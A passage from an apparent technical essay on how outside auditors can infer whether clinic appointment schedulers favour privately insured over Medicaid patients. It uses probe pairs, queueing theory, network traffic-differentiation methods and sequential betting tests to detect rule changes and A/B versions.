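Neighbouring urgency levels may have almost the same chance of an early slot, which makes it very hard to find the exact level where the chance crosses a target. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, which compares the problem to finding the dose that kills half of a population, therefore accepts any level whose chance is close enough to the target. An auditor of a competitive scheduler should similarly report how often patients at each urgency level get an early slot.

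### Measuring a trade-off

Competition moved both cutoffs by the same amount in this example, so the difference between them stayed at 3 points. That difference is the extra urgency a Medicaid patient needs to make up for not having private insurance. It describes the rule better than either cutoff does, and the auditor can estimate it by testing both payers on the same nights.

To measure the trade-off away from the cutoffs, the auditor needs to find a pair of probes that the scheduler ranks equally. Two probes can get the same date without being ranked equally. For example, under rule (c), a Medicaid probe at urgency 6 and a private probe at urgency 0 both get day 24, although their scores are 6 and 3.

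An auditor can see how requests are ranked when slots are short. Suppose the clinic also fills day 24 from the highest score down, only one slot remains that day, the next session is on day 38, and no other requests come in. The auditor sends a Medicaid probe at urgency 6 and a private probe at a chosen urgency, then repeats the test on a similar night with the arrival order reversed.

| Urgency of private probe | Who gets day 24 if Medicaid arrives first | Who gets day 24 if private arrives first |
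|---|---|---|
| 2 | Medicaid | Medicaid |
| 3 | Medicaid | private |
| 4 | private | private |

At urgency 3, the earlier request gets the slot in both orders, so the scheduler must rank the two requests equally. Private insurance is therefore worth 3 urgency points at this level. Competition between probes can spoil an ordinary paired test, but this test relies on it. The test is hard to run in practice because an outsider can seldom tell when exactly one slot is left.

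The auditor can find the equal pair by repeatedly halving the range of private urgency. Economists use a similar method to measure how people trade off the present against the future. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) proves that, if a single parameter describes the trade-off, a learner who picks the comparisons can estimate that parameter to within ε. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to log(1/ε) and does not depend on how many time periods the choices cover.

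One equal pair does not determine the trade-off at every urgency level. Suppose another clinic doubles the urgency of private patients instead of adding 3. A Medicaid request at urgency 6 still ranks equally with a private request at 3, but a Medicaid request at urgency 10 ranks equally with a private request at 5, rather than at 7 as under rule (c). A second measurement at urgency 10 would distinguish the clinics.

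### Scores with the same ranking

An auditor who knew how a scheduler ranked every possible pair of requests still could not recover the underlying scores. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of request *x*, and let *g* be any strictly increasing function, so *g*(*a*) > *g*(*b*) whenever *a* > *b*. Sorting requests by *g*(*s*(*x*)) then gives the same order and the same ties as sorting them by *s*(*x*).

Fixed cutoffs do not make the scale of the score identifiable, because the operator can transform them along with the scores. If the transformation *g* is strictly increasing, a score is at least 8 exactly when its transformed value is at least *g*(8). The original and transformed schedulers therefore give the same dates for every set of requests and every calendar.

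For example, let *g*(*s*) = 2ˢ. Rule (c) gives private patients a score of *u* + 3, which becomes 2ᵘ⁺³ = 8 × 2ᵘ. Medicaid patients' scores become 2ᵘ, and the cutoff becomes 2⁸ = 256. One software company might say that private insurance adds 3 points and another that it multiplies the score by eight, and both could be describing the same priority rule. The auditor can identify the trade-off of 3 urgency points, which is the same in both versions.

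When urgency takes only whole numbers, an auditor may not be able to determine even the trade-off exactly. Bonuses of 2.1 and 2.9 give the same ranking, because either one puts a private request at urgency 4 above a Medicaid request at 6, and a private request at 3 below it. The auditor can establish only that the bonus is between 2 and 3.

A large enough bonus gives the same order as strict payer priority. Suppose a clinic has no fixed cutoff, gives the earliest slots to the highest scores, and adds 11 points to private requests. If urgency runs from 0 to 10, private requests score at least 11 and Medicaid requests score at most 10, so every private request comes before every Medicaid request. The bonus doesn't change the order by urgency within each payer, because every private request gets the same number of points. Rule (a) therefore produces the same order, if both rules break ties the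 same way.

The same proof works for any bonus above 10. With a bonus of exactly 10, a private request at urgency 0 ties with a Medicaid request at urgency 10, and testing that pair in both arrival orders could reveal the difference. With a bonus of 11, no pair can reveal it, because no patient's urgency can outweigh the payer. The operator might still describe the software as weighing payer against urgency.

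The two rules would produce different results if the clinic extended its urgency scale. A Medicaid patient at a new urgency level of 12 would outrank a private patient at urgency 0 under the score, but not under strict priority. The results would also differ in a quiet week if the clinic kept the fixed cutoff of 8.

### Rules with several attributes

The number of probes an auditor needs depends heavily on how the scheduler combines attributes. In a linear score, each attribute adds points separately, so the auditor can measure how many urgency points each one is worth, one at a time. If each of three attributes has 64 possible point values, three binary searches take 18 comparisons in total without noise. This total grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

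This efficiency depends on being able to invent requests. Wang and Dughmi show that a learner who can combine attributes freely can find a linear rule with two numerical attributes in a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε), while a learner who can only choose from a given list of cases may need a number proportional to 1/ε. An auditor who relies on volunteers' own records is limited to such a list, and can't create the patient whose attributes would be most informative.

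When auditors can only choose tests from a given list, rare outcomes can increase the number of tests they need. According to *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), this number can grow roughly in proportion to the number of attributes divided by the share of cases that get the rarer answer. If only 1% of a clinic's patients get an early slot, dividing by that share means multiplying by 100. These results support the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) that auditors should at least be able to observe a system's answers to queries of their own choice.

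A lexicographic rule ranks requests by the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties, as strict payer priority does with payer and urgency. To test whether payer comes before urgency, the auditor compares a private request at urgency 0 with a Medicaid request at 10. More generally, the auditor sets the smallest advantage on one attribute against the largest disadvantage on another. If the auditor already knows that a rule is lexicographic and which values it favours, they can find the order of importance by sorting the attributes with these comparisons. Five attributes have 120 possible orders, and seven comparisons are enough to identify the right one.

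An auditor can also learn lexicographic preferences efficiently from past choices. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) derives an upper bound on the number of choices needed that grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. But an auditor who finds a lexicographic order still cannot rule out a linear score with very large weights.

Decision trees can be much harder to reconstruct. A tree may divide each attribute into bands and give every combination of bands its own date. Three cutoffs divide an attribute into four bands, so three attributes produce 4³ = 64 combinations and six produce 4,096. The auditor needs at least one probe in each combination, because its date may be impossible to infer from the others. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) prove in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that the worst-case number of queries for their reconstruction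 method grows with the product of the attributes' cutoff counts.

Khouna and colleagues aim for functional equivalence, meaning that the reconstructed model gives the same answer as the original for every possible input. Their method achieves this for decision trees, and in their experiments it needed far fewer queries than an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues. However, both methods need more information than a scheduler normally provides. Along with each answer, the earlier method needs the branch of the tree that produced it, and Khouna and colleagues' method needs a counterfactual explanation, which is the most similar input that would have received a different answer.

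Without such information, an auditor who gets the same date at several points in a region can't rule out a narrow exception elsewhere in it. Testing every combination would show whether one exists, but three attributes with 64 levels each have 262,144 combinations.

Khouna and colleagues note that transparency requirements, including those in the EU's AI Act, encourage companies to provide explanations. If a clinic told a Medicaid patient at urgency 6 that day 10 would have required at least urgency 8, the auditor would learn that night's cutoff from a single probe.

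## What waits under different load reveal

At the hypothetical clinic, how urgent a patient's case had to be to get an early slot depended on who else had asked that day. Waiting times also depend on demand, so the same priority rule can produce a small gap in waits in a quiet month and a large one in a busy month. How the gap changes with load is evidence about the rule. Most methods for using this evidence come from research on computer networks, where engineers have inferred the rules of routers, the devices that forward packets of data.

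### How load changes the gap

Suppose a clinic calls the next patient from its waiting list whenever the doctor is free. It calls Medicaid patients only when no private patient is waiting, but it never interrupts a visit. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, this is a two-class non-preemptive priority queue.

Let ρ₁ be the load from private patients, ρ₂ the load from Medicaid patients, and ρ their sum. Let *W*₀ be the average time until the current visit ends, counting as zero when the doctor is free. A new private patient waits for the current visit and for the private patients already on the list. If requests arrive at random, those patients take up ρ₁*W*₁ of the doctor's time on average, where *W*₁ is the mean private wait. So *W*₁ = *W*₀ + ρ₁*W*₁, which gives

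*W*₁ = *W*₀ / (1 − ρ₁).

A Medicaid patient waits for the current visit, for everyone already on the list, and for private patients who arrive later and go first. The mean Medicaid wait is therefore *W*₂ = *W*₀ + ρ₁*W*₁ + ρ₂*W*₂ + ρ₁*W*₂. The first two terms add up to *W*₁, so

*W*₂ = *W*₁ / (1 − ρ) = *W*₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

A service time is the average time that one patient takes up. If the lengths of visits follow an exponential distribution, with many short visits and a few very long ones, *W*₀ equals ρ service times. With ρ₁ = 0.4, the formulas give these waits in service times:

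| Total load | Mean private wait | Mean Medicaid wait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 13.5 |

Total demand is an eighth higher in the second row, but the gap is about 2.5 times as large. If the clinic can see three new patients a week, a service time is 7/3 days, and the gap grows from about 12 days to more than 31. The rule is the same in both rows, but an auditor who tested the clinic at both times might conclude that it had become stricter with Medicaid patients. A regulator who compared two clinics with this rule might accuse the busier one of discriminating more.

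Real clinics differ from this model. If all visits took equally long, *W*₀ and all four waits would be half as large, although the gap would still grow 2.5-fold. Some patients would give up during a long wait, which would slow the growth. The formulas describe long-run averages, which a busy queue approaches slowly. At a load of 0.9, the time scale for this approach is roughly 1 / (1 − √0.9)² = 380 service times, or almost two and a half years at three patients a week. One busy month would therefore produce only part of the increase.

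### Why mean waits cannot identify the rule

Leonard Kleinrock, who applied queueing theory to computer networks, showed that priority can only redistribute waiting. For two classes, his conservation law is

ρ₁*W*₁ + ρ₂*W*₂ = ρ*W*₀ / (1 − ρ).

With random arrivals, the sum of the two payers' mean waits, each weighted by that payer's load, is the same under any rule that never interrupts a visit, ignores how long each visit will take, and never leaves the doctor idle while somebody is waiting. At a total load of 0.8, split equally between the payers, this weighted sum is 3.2, so the two mean waits must add up to 8 service times. Strict priority gives mean waits of 1.33 and 6.67, and order of arrival gives 4 and 4.

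An auditor who knows the load and the mean private wait therefore learns nothing more about the rule from the mean Medicaid wait. Suppose the waits are 2 and 6 service times. At least three rules could produce them:

- Head start: the clinic goes by date of request, but treats private requests as if they had arrived a fixed number of days earlier.
- Lottery: when patients with both payers are waiting, the clinic draws lots, with odds that favour private patients.
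- Alternation: each time the list empties, the clinic chooses at random between strict priority (75% of the time) and order of arrival (25%), and keeps to that choice until the list empties again.

Under alternation, the mean private wait is 0.75 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Under the other two rules, a stronger preference reduces the private wait smoothly from 4 towards 1.33, so some head start and some odds must each give exactly 2. By the conservation law, the Medicaid wait is then 6 in all three cases.

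Engineers have designed adjustable rules like these. In a master's thesis, Tan analyses a scheduler that uses a form of lottery to give classes of packets different relative delays. Osipova (2007), in *Comparison of the Discriminatory Processor Sharing Policies*, studies a rule by Kleinrock that serves everyone at once, at speeds that depend on each class's weight. The operator can favour one class by changing the weights.

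Waits of 1.33 and 6.67 would be more informative to an auditor who knew the load, because only strict priority produces them at this load. Waits of 2 and 6 could also come from strict priority at a clinic with a load of two-thirds, split equally, whose visits take twice as long. Under strict priority, the ratio of the waits is *W*₂ / *W*₁ = 1 / (1 − ρ), so an auditor who knew only that the load was between 0.8 and 0.9 would have to accept any ratio from 5 to 10 as consistent with strict priority.

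### How one payer's demand affects the other's wait

Rules that produce similar waits at one load can produce very different waits when demand changes. The table compares three rules as total load rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Each cell gives the mean wait for private patients, then for Medicaid patients, in service times. Under separate calendars, each payer's patients get half of the doctor's time.

| Rule | Original demand | More Medicaid demand | More private demand |
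|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 4.0 and 4.0 | 5.7 and 5.7 | 5.7 and 5.7 |
| Strict priority | 1.3 and 6.7 | 1.4 and 9.4 | 1.5 and 10.3 |
| Separate calendars | 8.0 and 8.0 | 8.0 and 18.0 | 18.0 and 8.0 |

Extra Medicaid demand lengthens private waits considerably when patients are seen in order of arrival. It hardly changes them under strict priority, where the only Medicaid visit that can delay a private patient is one that has already begun, and it has no effect under separate calendars. Extra private demand distinguishes the last two rules more clearly, because it lengthens the Medicaid wait by about half under strict priority and doesn't change it under separate calendars.

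Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam (2013), in *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers*, treat this effect as a privacy threat, because a user of a shared scheduler can use their own delays to learn about another user's activity. They show that serving jobs in order of arrival leaks the most information and that giving each user fixed time slots leaks none. In earlier work, they sent evenly spaced test packets to a home internet router and found that the packets' travel times rose and fell with the traffic the resident was receiving.

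With a head start, unlike with strict priority, the average gap between Medicaid and private patients' waits can't exceed the head start, however busy the clinic is. Suppose private patients get a head start of 14 days. A private patient who asks 14 days after a Medicaid patient ties with that patient, and the clinic takes the earlier request first. The Medicaid patient therefore waits at most 14 days longer than the private patient.

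Other rules are visible only if the auditor looks at both short and long intervals. Kanuparthy and Dovrolis's *ShaperProbe* describes traffic shapers, which forward a burst of data at full speed up to a maximum size and then slow down the rest. A clinic could similarly accept eight new Medicaid patients at once and two a week after that. It could take ten in the first week, but no more than 28 in ten weeks, an average of 2.8 a week. An auditor who watched only the first week would greatly overestimate the clinic's capacity for Medicaid patients.

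### Inferring a router's rule from its traffic

Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Measurement-Based Characterization and Classification of QoS-Enhanced Systems*, combined such evidence in a statistical test. They wanted a network's customers to be able to infer its rule by recording when packets entered and left, without sending any of their own. The test chooses between three rules:

- Strict priority always sends packets from a higher class first.
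- Weighted fair queueing guarantees each class a share of the capacity whenever it has packets waiting, and lets the other classes use what it doesn't need.
- Earliest deadline first gives each class a delay bound, adds the bound to each packet's arrival time and sends the packet with the earliest resulting deadline. With two classes, this is a head start equal to the difference between their bounds.

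Kuzmanovic and Knightly describe each rule by a service envelope, which is the amount of service a class can get over an interval of length *t* if it always has something waiting. Imagine a clinic with *C* slots a week that receives *B*(*t*) private requests in *t* weeks. The envelopes for its Medicaid patients would be

strict priority: *S*(*t*) = max(0, *Ct* − *B*(*t*)),

weighted fair queueing: *S*(*t*) = φ*Ct* + max(0, (1 − φ)*Ct* − *B*(*t*)),

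earliest deadline first: *S*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* + *D*) − *B*(*t* + δ₂ − δ₁)).

Here φ is the share guaranteed to Medicaid patients, *D* is their mean delay, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the delay bounds for private and Medicaid patients. With 10 slots a week and a 30% guarantee, the first two rules would leave these numbers of slots for Medicaid patients over four weeks:

| Private requests | Strict priority | Weighted fair queueing |
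|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 40 | 0 | 12 |

The rules differ only when private patients want more than their 28 slots. In the third envelope, the shift in time reflects the head start that private requests get. With bounds of 7 days for private requests and 21 for Medicaid, a Medicaid request from day 0 has a deadline of day 21. A private request from day 10 has a deadline of day 17 and goes before it, but one from day 15 has a deadline of day 22 and goes after it.

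Kuzmanovic and Knightly measured demand and service over 50 interval lengths, from 10 to 500 milliseconds. They assumed that demand was normally distributed, which let them calculate how much service would vary under each rule. For example, the distribution of service has a sharp lower limit at the guaranteed share under weighted fair queueing, but not under strict priority.

For each rule, the test finds the settings, such as weights or delay bounds, that make the measured service most likely. It then chooses the rule whose best settings give the highest likelihood. This is a generalized likelihood ratio test. Each interval length produces a separate choice, and the final result is the majority choice.

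In simulations of a router with two classes, the test correctly identified weighted fair queueing 94% of the time. It always identified earliest deadline first when one class had a bound of 20 milliseconds and the other had 40, 60 or 80. The closer the bounds were, the more errors it made at individual interval lengths, and with equal bounds the router would send packets in order of arrival. Short intervals gave the best evidence of deadlines, while longer ones gave better evidence of guaranteed shares because a router that has to send whole packets can't divide a few milliseconds exactly.

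Once they knew that a router used weighted fair queueing, Kuzmanovic and Knightly could estimate the weights. 95% of their estimates were within 1.4% of the true value with ten seconds of data, and within 11% with two seconds. *Measuring Service in Multi-Class Networks* (2001), an earlier version of the work, points out that strict priority between two classes is the same as weighted fair queueing with weights of 1 and 0. It would therefore be very hard to distinguish a clinic that guarantees Medicaid patients 1% of its slots from one that guarantees them none.

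### When the traffic hides the rule

The test did much worse on a simulated web server, where response times also depended on the sizes of the files that users requested. It recognized order of arrival in all 250 tests, but weighted fair queueing in only 15 of 250. File sizes varied so much that weighted fair queueing also looked like order of arrival. When Kuzmanovic and Knightly replaced every file above 10 kilobytes with a 4-kilobyte file, the majority decision was correct in nine of ten simulations, and in all ten when they counted only interval lengths at which demand varied much more than total service. In their introduction, they claim over 90% accuracy for web servers, but this applies only to the altered files and comes from very few simulations.

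A clinic could have the same problem if holidays, illness and cancellations make the supply of slots vary more than patients' demand. Kuzmanovic and Knightly show that the rule can't be inferred if arrivals never vary. Demand also has to be high enough for the classes to compete. In one typical case, estimating the weights to within 5% without sending extra traffic required an average load of at least 62%.

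Even accurate estimates may not match the operator's settings. In another simulation, the server guaranteed one class 70% of its processor time, but the estimated share was 59%. Saturating the server with requests produced almost the same estimate. The share was lower than the setting because the service users received also depended on how many requests were present and how much processor time each one needed. For an auditor who wants to know how the scheduler treats patients, the 59% is more useful, but the difference does not justify accusing an operator of misreporting its settings.

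A likelihood test also returns the best-fitting candidate rule even if the true rule is not among the candidates. An auditor who ran it on data from the alternating clinic would get one of the three candidates. Kuzmanovic and Knightly's method can include other rules, but only if someone works out their envelopes first.

### Creating congestion

Network researchers can create a busy period instead of waiting for one. *POPI*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, describes a tool that briefly fills a network path with packets, then compares how many of each type the path loses. They tested 26 types on each path, including web, email and file-sharing traffic. They sent 32 bursts about ten seconds apart. Each burst had 1,040 packets, 40 of each type, in random order.

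POPI ranks the types by their losses within each burst, then averages each type's ranks over all bursts. If the path treats the types equally, the ranks vary at random and the averages are close together. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, POPI splits the types into groups with different priorities.

Ranks are useful because packets in the same burst tend to get lost together, which makes ordinary calculations with loss rates unreliable. On two paths, the low-priority types lost only one or two more packets per burst than the others, but they did so consistently enough that the difference was visible in their ranks. On another path, most packets of some types disappeared in the first burst, apparently because of a firewall, but later bursts showed no difference. The loss rates on that path differed widely, but the average ranks did not, so POPI correctly did not flag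 it.

Lu and colleagues tested 156 paths between sites of PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, and POPI flagged 15. They confirmed 13 by measuring losses at each router on the path. They could not check one of the other two, and they considered the last a false alarm. Network operators replied about seven paths and confirmed the finding each time. Lu and colleagues also checked 12 unflagged paths with relatively large differences in rank and found no priority there. This is stronger evidence than Kuzmanovic and Knightly's simulations, although POPI has the simpler task of detecting which types of traffic get worse treatment and does not identify the rule.

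Congestion can also hide unequal shares. In 310 simulations of a router that gave two classes 20% and 80% of its capacity, POPI failed ten times, each time when the mix of packets pushed both classes above their shares. Similarly, if a clinic reserves most slots for private patients but also has far more of them, private and other patients may wait equally long. An auditor would see the unequal shares only when the mix of demand changed.

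Lu and colleagues measured losses instead of delays because delays often have other causes. In a second experiment, they compared losses with packets arriving out of order, which is a sign of unequal delays. The reordering test flagged 56 paths and the loss test flagged 19, with only 7 in common. Many of the 56 had routers that processed some packets more slowly or split traffic between parallel links, but weren't intended to give any traffic priority. Conversely, when they tested a router that discarded packets above a fixed limit, the packets that got through had no extra delay.

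An auditor could make both mistakes when studying clinics. A slow insurance check can delay appointments without any priority rule, and a clinic with a monthly quota can turn some Medicaid patients away without changing the appointment dates of the Medicaid patients it accepts.

Kanuparthy and Dovrolis (2010) developed DiffProbe, which compares the delays and losses of two streams of packets. One imitates an application such as internet calls, and the other is a reference stream that the provider has no reason to slow down. DiffProbe sends both at once and then increases the reference stream until the link is full. *FairNet* (2021) notes that another tool, Glasnost, runs its two streams one after the other, so a change in other people's traffic between the runs could look like discrimination. Auditors of clinics face the same timing problem in a paired test.

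DiffProbe includes a method for distinguishing strict priority from variants of weighted fair queueing. The two can be distinguished when the link is full. Suppose a link carries 10 megabits per second, the application sends 1, and the reference stream has higher priority. When the reference stream sends 5, all the traffic gets through under either rule. When it sends 12, strict priority leaves no capacity for the application, but weighted fair queueing with a 20% guarantee would reserve up to 2 megabits per second for the application, so all its traffic would still get through.

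Researchers can also learn from congestion that they don't cause. In *Detecting Traffic Differentiation in Backbone ISPs with NetPolice*, Zhang, Mao and Zhang (2009) tested 18 large internet providers over ten weeks in 2008. They sent only one packet per second to each router they measured, and repeated this 200 times. Four providers treated some applications much worse than web traffic, and some differences in loss rates exceeded 5 percentage points. The differences became more significant as the network got busier, so Zhang and colleagues infer that competition for capacity probably triggers them. That is plausible, but a fixed rule can also produce larger differences at higher load, so the result doesn't mean that the providers switched to a different rule at busy times.

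### Slots that only one payer can see

A queue's order matters only if patients compete for the same slots. Some clinics withhold slots from certain patients even when nobody else wants those slots. Kuzmanovic and Knightly call such systems non-work-conserving, and the conservation law doesn't apply to them. In the example with separate calendars, the mean wait for each payer's patients is 8 service times at a load of 0.8, compared with 4 under order of arrival, because the doctor is sometimes idle while the other payer's patients wait.

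Under immediate offer, an auditor can detect withheld slots without measuring the load. Suppose a booking site shows a private patient a slot on day 4, while a Medicaid patient who searches at the same moment sees nothing before day 30. No earlier patient has taken the day 4 slot, since it is still open, and later patients can't affect what the site shows now. Queue order therefore can't explain the gap, so the site must be restricting the slot. The gaps at individual practices in the Berlin audit likewise suggest restricted slots rather than just high demand, except where a booking or cancellation changed the calendar between the two searches.

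An auditor cannot tell from the test whether the clinic closes the slot because of the payer, the fee or a no-show prediction. The restriction may also be temporary. An auditor could search for the same slot every day to see whether the clinic opens it to Medicaid patients shortly before the appointment date. If the clinic follows Littlewood's rule, it would withhold fewer slots when it expects less private demand, so the number of withheld slots can change even if the rule does not.

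When a clinic pools requests, a later date for a Medicaid patient than for a private patient doesn't show that the clinic withheld an earlier slot, because the private patient may have taken the last one. The auditor needs evidence that an early slot stayed open. For example, if the clinic gives a Medicaid probe day 24 and offers a new private probe day 10 the next night, either it withheld the day 10 slot or somebody cancelled in between. If this happens on many nights, cancellations become an unlikely explanation.

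### What a clinic auditor can do

The network methods need much larger samples than a clinic can provide. Kuzmanovic and Knightly's simulated router could send up to 3,750 packets in ten seconds. A clinic with six slots for new patients every two weeks would need 24 years to see that many people. Their method also requires a record of every request and visit, which the auditor can't collect.

An auditor also could not create congestion at a clinic the way POPI does on a network. Six fake bookings would fill a session and delay patients who need care. Searching a booking site without reserving anything is much safer, because it adds nothing to the load. The auditor can repeat these searches daily for months, much as Zhang and colleagues sent a few packets at a time and waited for the network to become busy.

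The number of open slots is a rough guide to how busy a clinic is, but it mixes up demand, capacity and withheld slots. Ten open slots might mean low demand or an extra session. Knowing about events outside the clinic helps. If a nearby practice that mainly serves Medicaid patients closes, Medicaid demand at the remaining clinics should rise. If private waits then rise too, Medicaid and private patients probably share slots. If only Medicaid waits rise, strict priority or separate calendars are more likely. Those two could be easier to distinguish when private demand increases, for instance after a large employer moves to the area.

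Such events are weaker evidence than a network experiment because other things may change at the same time. A doctor may add sessions, or the clinic may change its rule in response to the extra demand. The auditor can compare the clinic with similar ones that the closure did not affect, but small samples would still make it hard to distinguish rules that respond similarly.

POPI's ranking method needs much less data. An auditor could search under four insurance plans each week, rank the plans by wait and average the ranks over 16 weeks. By the formula of Lu and colleagues, a difference of just over one place between the highest and lowest averages would be significant at the 5% level. This assumes the weeks are independent, so the auditor should leave enough time between searches for most of the calendar to change.

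## Rules that change during the audit

An auditor who ranks insurance plans from 16 weekly searches assumes that the clinic uses the same priority rule every week. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, quotes a definition by Raji and Buolamwini in which the auditor collects outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model". But the operator of a working scheduler may replace the rule (drift) or run several versions at once on different users (an A/B test). An adaptive scheduler changes its own rule as it receives requests and bookings, including the auditor's.

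### A fixed panel and a control pair

To detect drift, an auditor has to repeat the same test. In a fixed panel, the auditor sends the same pairs of probes to the same clinics each week, with the same payers, plans and reasons for the visit. If the auditor picked new clinics each month, the average gap could change even though no clinic had changed. For example, if six of January's ten clinics had a 20-day gap and the rest had none, the average would be 12 days. If only four of February's ten clinics had a 20-day gap and the rest had none, the average would be 8 days.

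Alongside each payer pair, the auditor sends a control pair of probes with no relevant differences, such as two private patients with the same plan and complaint. If the control probes get different dates, the payer can't be the cause. The difference must come from a booking made between the two searches, a random element in the software or an A/B test.

Suppose the payer gap at a clinic rises from 5 days to 15 in May. If the control pair still gets matching dates, the clinic has probably changed how it treats the payers. If the control dates have also started to differ by 10 days in either direction, the dates have become noisier, and the May figure is only weak evidence of such a change.

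### Checking the results every week

The auditor will want to look at the results every week and stop once they are clear. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because each new test is another chance of a false alarm. If a clinic ignores the payer and the auditor tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

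Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets each week that the Medicaid probe will get the later date. If the clinic ignores the payer, the bets are fair, and the bettor is unlikely ever to become rich. Let *m* and *p* be the Medicaid and private waits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. After each pair, the wealth changes to

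new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(*m* − *p*)).

The size of the bet, λ, can be anything from −1 to 1, but the auditor must fix it before seeing that week's dates. Under Ville's inequality, the wealth of someone making fair bets reaches 1/α with probability at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the auditor therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

To rescale the waits, the auditor could count any wait above 28 days as 28 and divide by 28. With λ = 0.5, a first week in which Medicaid gets day 24 and private gets day 10 produces

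1 × (1 + 0.5 × (24/28 − 10/28)) = 1.25.

The same dates a week later would raise the wealth to 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. Equal dates would leave it unchanged, and a private wait 14 days longer than the Medicaid wait would cut it by a quarter. If the Medicaid wait is 14 days longer every week, the wealth passes 20 in week 14.

The weeks don't have to be independent. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide which probe in each pair names Medicaid, and the clinic ignores the payer, a gap is equally likely in either direction, whatever happened before. The bet is then fair even if busy weeks tend to follow one another.

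As in an ordinary paired test, halving the gap roughly quadruples the expected number of pairs needed. A fixed bet also loses wealth when there is no steady gap, because a 25% gain followed by a 25% loss leaves 94% of the original wealth. After 20 weeks of alternating gains and losses, the wealth would be about 0.52, and a steady 14-day gap that began then would take 17 weeks to trigger the alarm.

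Chugg and colleagues adjust the size of the bet after each result. They prove that the expected delay after a lasting change is then the same, up to a constant factor, as if the difference had existed from the start. They give no such guarantee for a difference that appears and then disappears.

One experiment used a fair model of US census data for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. The betting test kept its false alarms at the chosen rate. Repeated permutation tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Correcting for repeated testing made these tests slower and still did not fully control false alarms after the switch. The comparison supports the betting test, but the test's speed here is hard to apply to a clinic because the paper gives the difference between the groups as about 1.1, which is impossible for outputs between 0 and 1.

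An auditor who already knows that a clinic has a gap will want to know whether it has grown. To test this, Chugg and colleagues subtract a tolerated difference ε from *m* − *p*, so the payoff becomes 1 + λ(*m* − *p* − ε). The old gap can serve as ε. If the old gap was 7 days, ε is 7/28 = 0.25. A new gap of 14 days then multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 1.125 each week, and the alarm comes after 26 weeks, almost twice as long as it takes to detect any gap.

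The old gap is only an estimate. If it could have been as large as 10 days, the auditor should use 10 for ε, or the alarm may go off at a clinic that has changed nothing. Detecting a rise to 14 days would then take 44 weeks.

### New rule or new demand?

Even a valid alarm doesn't establish drift, because a gap can more than double under the same priority rule when a clinic gets busier. With immediate offer, the auditor can often separate the two by recording every slot that each profile sees. Here is a clinic that shows Medicaid patients nothing before day 15, at least at first:

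| Month | Slots the private profile sees | Slots the Medicaid profile sees | Gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | days 3, 10, 17 and 24 | days 17 and 24 | 14 |
| March | days 17 and 24 | days 17 and 24 | 0 |
| May | days 3, 10, 17 and 24 | day 24 | 21 |

The gap disappears in March because other patients have taken the early slots, not because the rule has changed. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have wrongly reported a reform. The 15-day limit explains the results in both January and March. It doesn't explain May, when the slot on day 17 is open but isn't shown to the Medicaid profile. The old rule would have shown that slot to both profiles, however busy the clinic was.

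If the same thing happens for several weeks, a mislabelled slot is an unlikely explanation. The auditor still can't conclude that somebody rewrote the software, because a clinic that follows Littlewood's rule may be expecting more private patients.

When a clinic pools requests, the auditor can't see which slots are open, but can compare the clinic with others. If its gap rises by 10 days while the gaps at similar clinics nearby rise by 8, most of the increase is probably due to demand in the area. This comparison can easily mislead, because the same extra demand changes the gap by different amounts under different rules. Timing may be better evidence. If the gap jumps in the same week at thirty clinics that use one company's software, but not at neighbouring clinics that use another's, a software update is a much more likely cause than a rise in demand.

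### When users get different versions

A fixed panel can't detect an A/B test that was already running when the audit began. For example, two booking sites could both always give private patients day 10 and have an average gap of 7 days between private and Medicaid patients. The first site gives every Medicaid patient day 17. The second is testing a new version on half of its users, and gives Medicaid patients day 24 in the new version and day 10 in the old one.

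The average gap is 7 days at both sites, but they treat patients very differently. At the second site, half of Medicaid patients face a 14-day gap and the rest face none.

The auditor can tell them apart with twin accounts that have the same payer, age, history, device and location, and make the same search at the same time. Repeating the search from a single account can help show whether the site chooses the version once for each user or again for each search.

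| How the site produces a 7-day average gap | Twin Medicaid accounts | One Medicaid account searching twice |
|---|---|---|
| Day 17 for all Medicaid patients | always agree | always agrees |
| Day 10 or 24, chosen once for each account | disagree half the time | always agrees |
| Day 10 or 24, chosen at each search | disagree half the time | disagrees half the time |

If half of the accounts were in each version, both twins would be in the same version in all five pairs only 1/2⁵ = 3% of the time. Comparing all ten accounts with each other is more informative, because all ten would be in the same version only 0.2% of the time.

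A paired test can give a misleading result during an A/B test. If the private probe is assigned to one version and the Medicaid probe to the other, the gap may have nothing to do with the payer. The swap check in Berlin offers some protection against this, because the dates would not have followed the insurance if the gap had arisen from Doctolib assigning the two profiles to different versions. But two profiles can't show whether other users saw a version with a smaller gap or none.

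### The chance of meeting a rare version

Operators often try out a new version on a small share of users. If a version goes to a share *q* of accounts, the chance that *n* independent accounts include at least one with that version is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *q*).

This gives 59 accounts for a version shown to 5% of users and 299 for one shown to 1%. Dividing 3 by the share of users gives almost the same answer.

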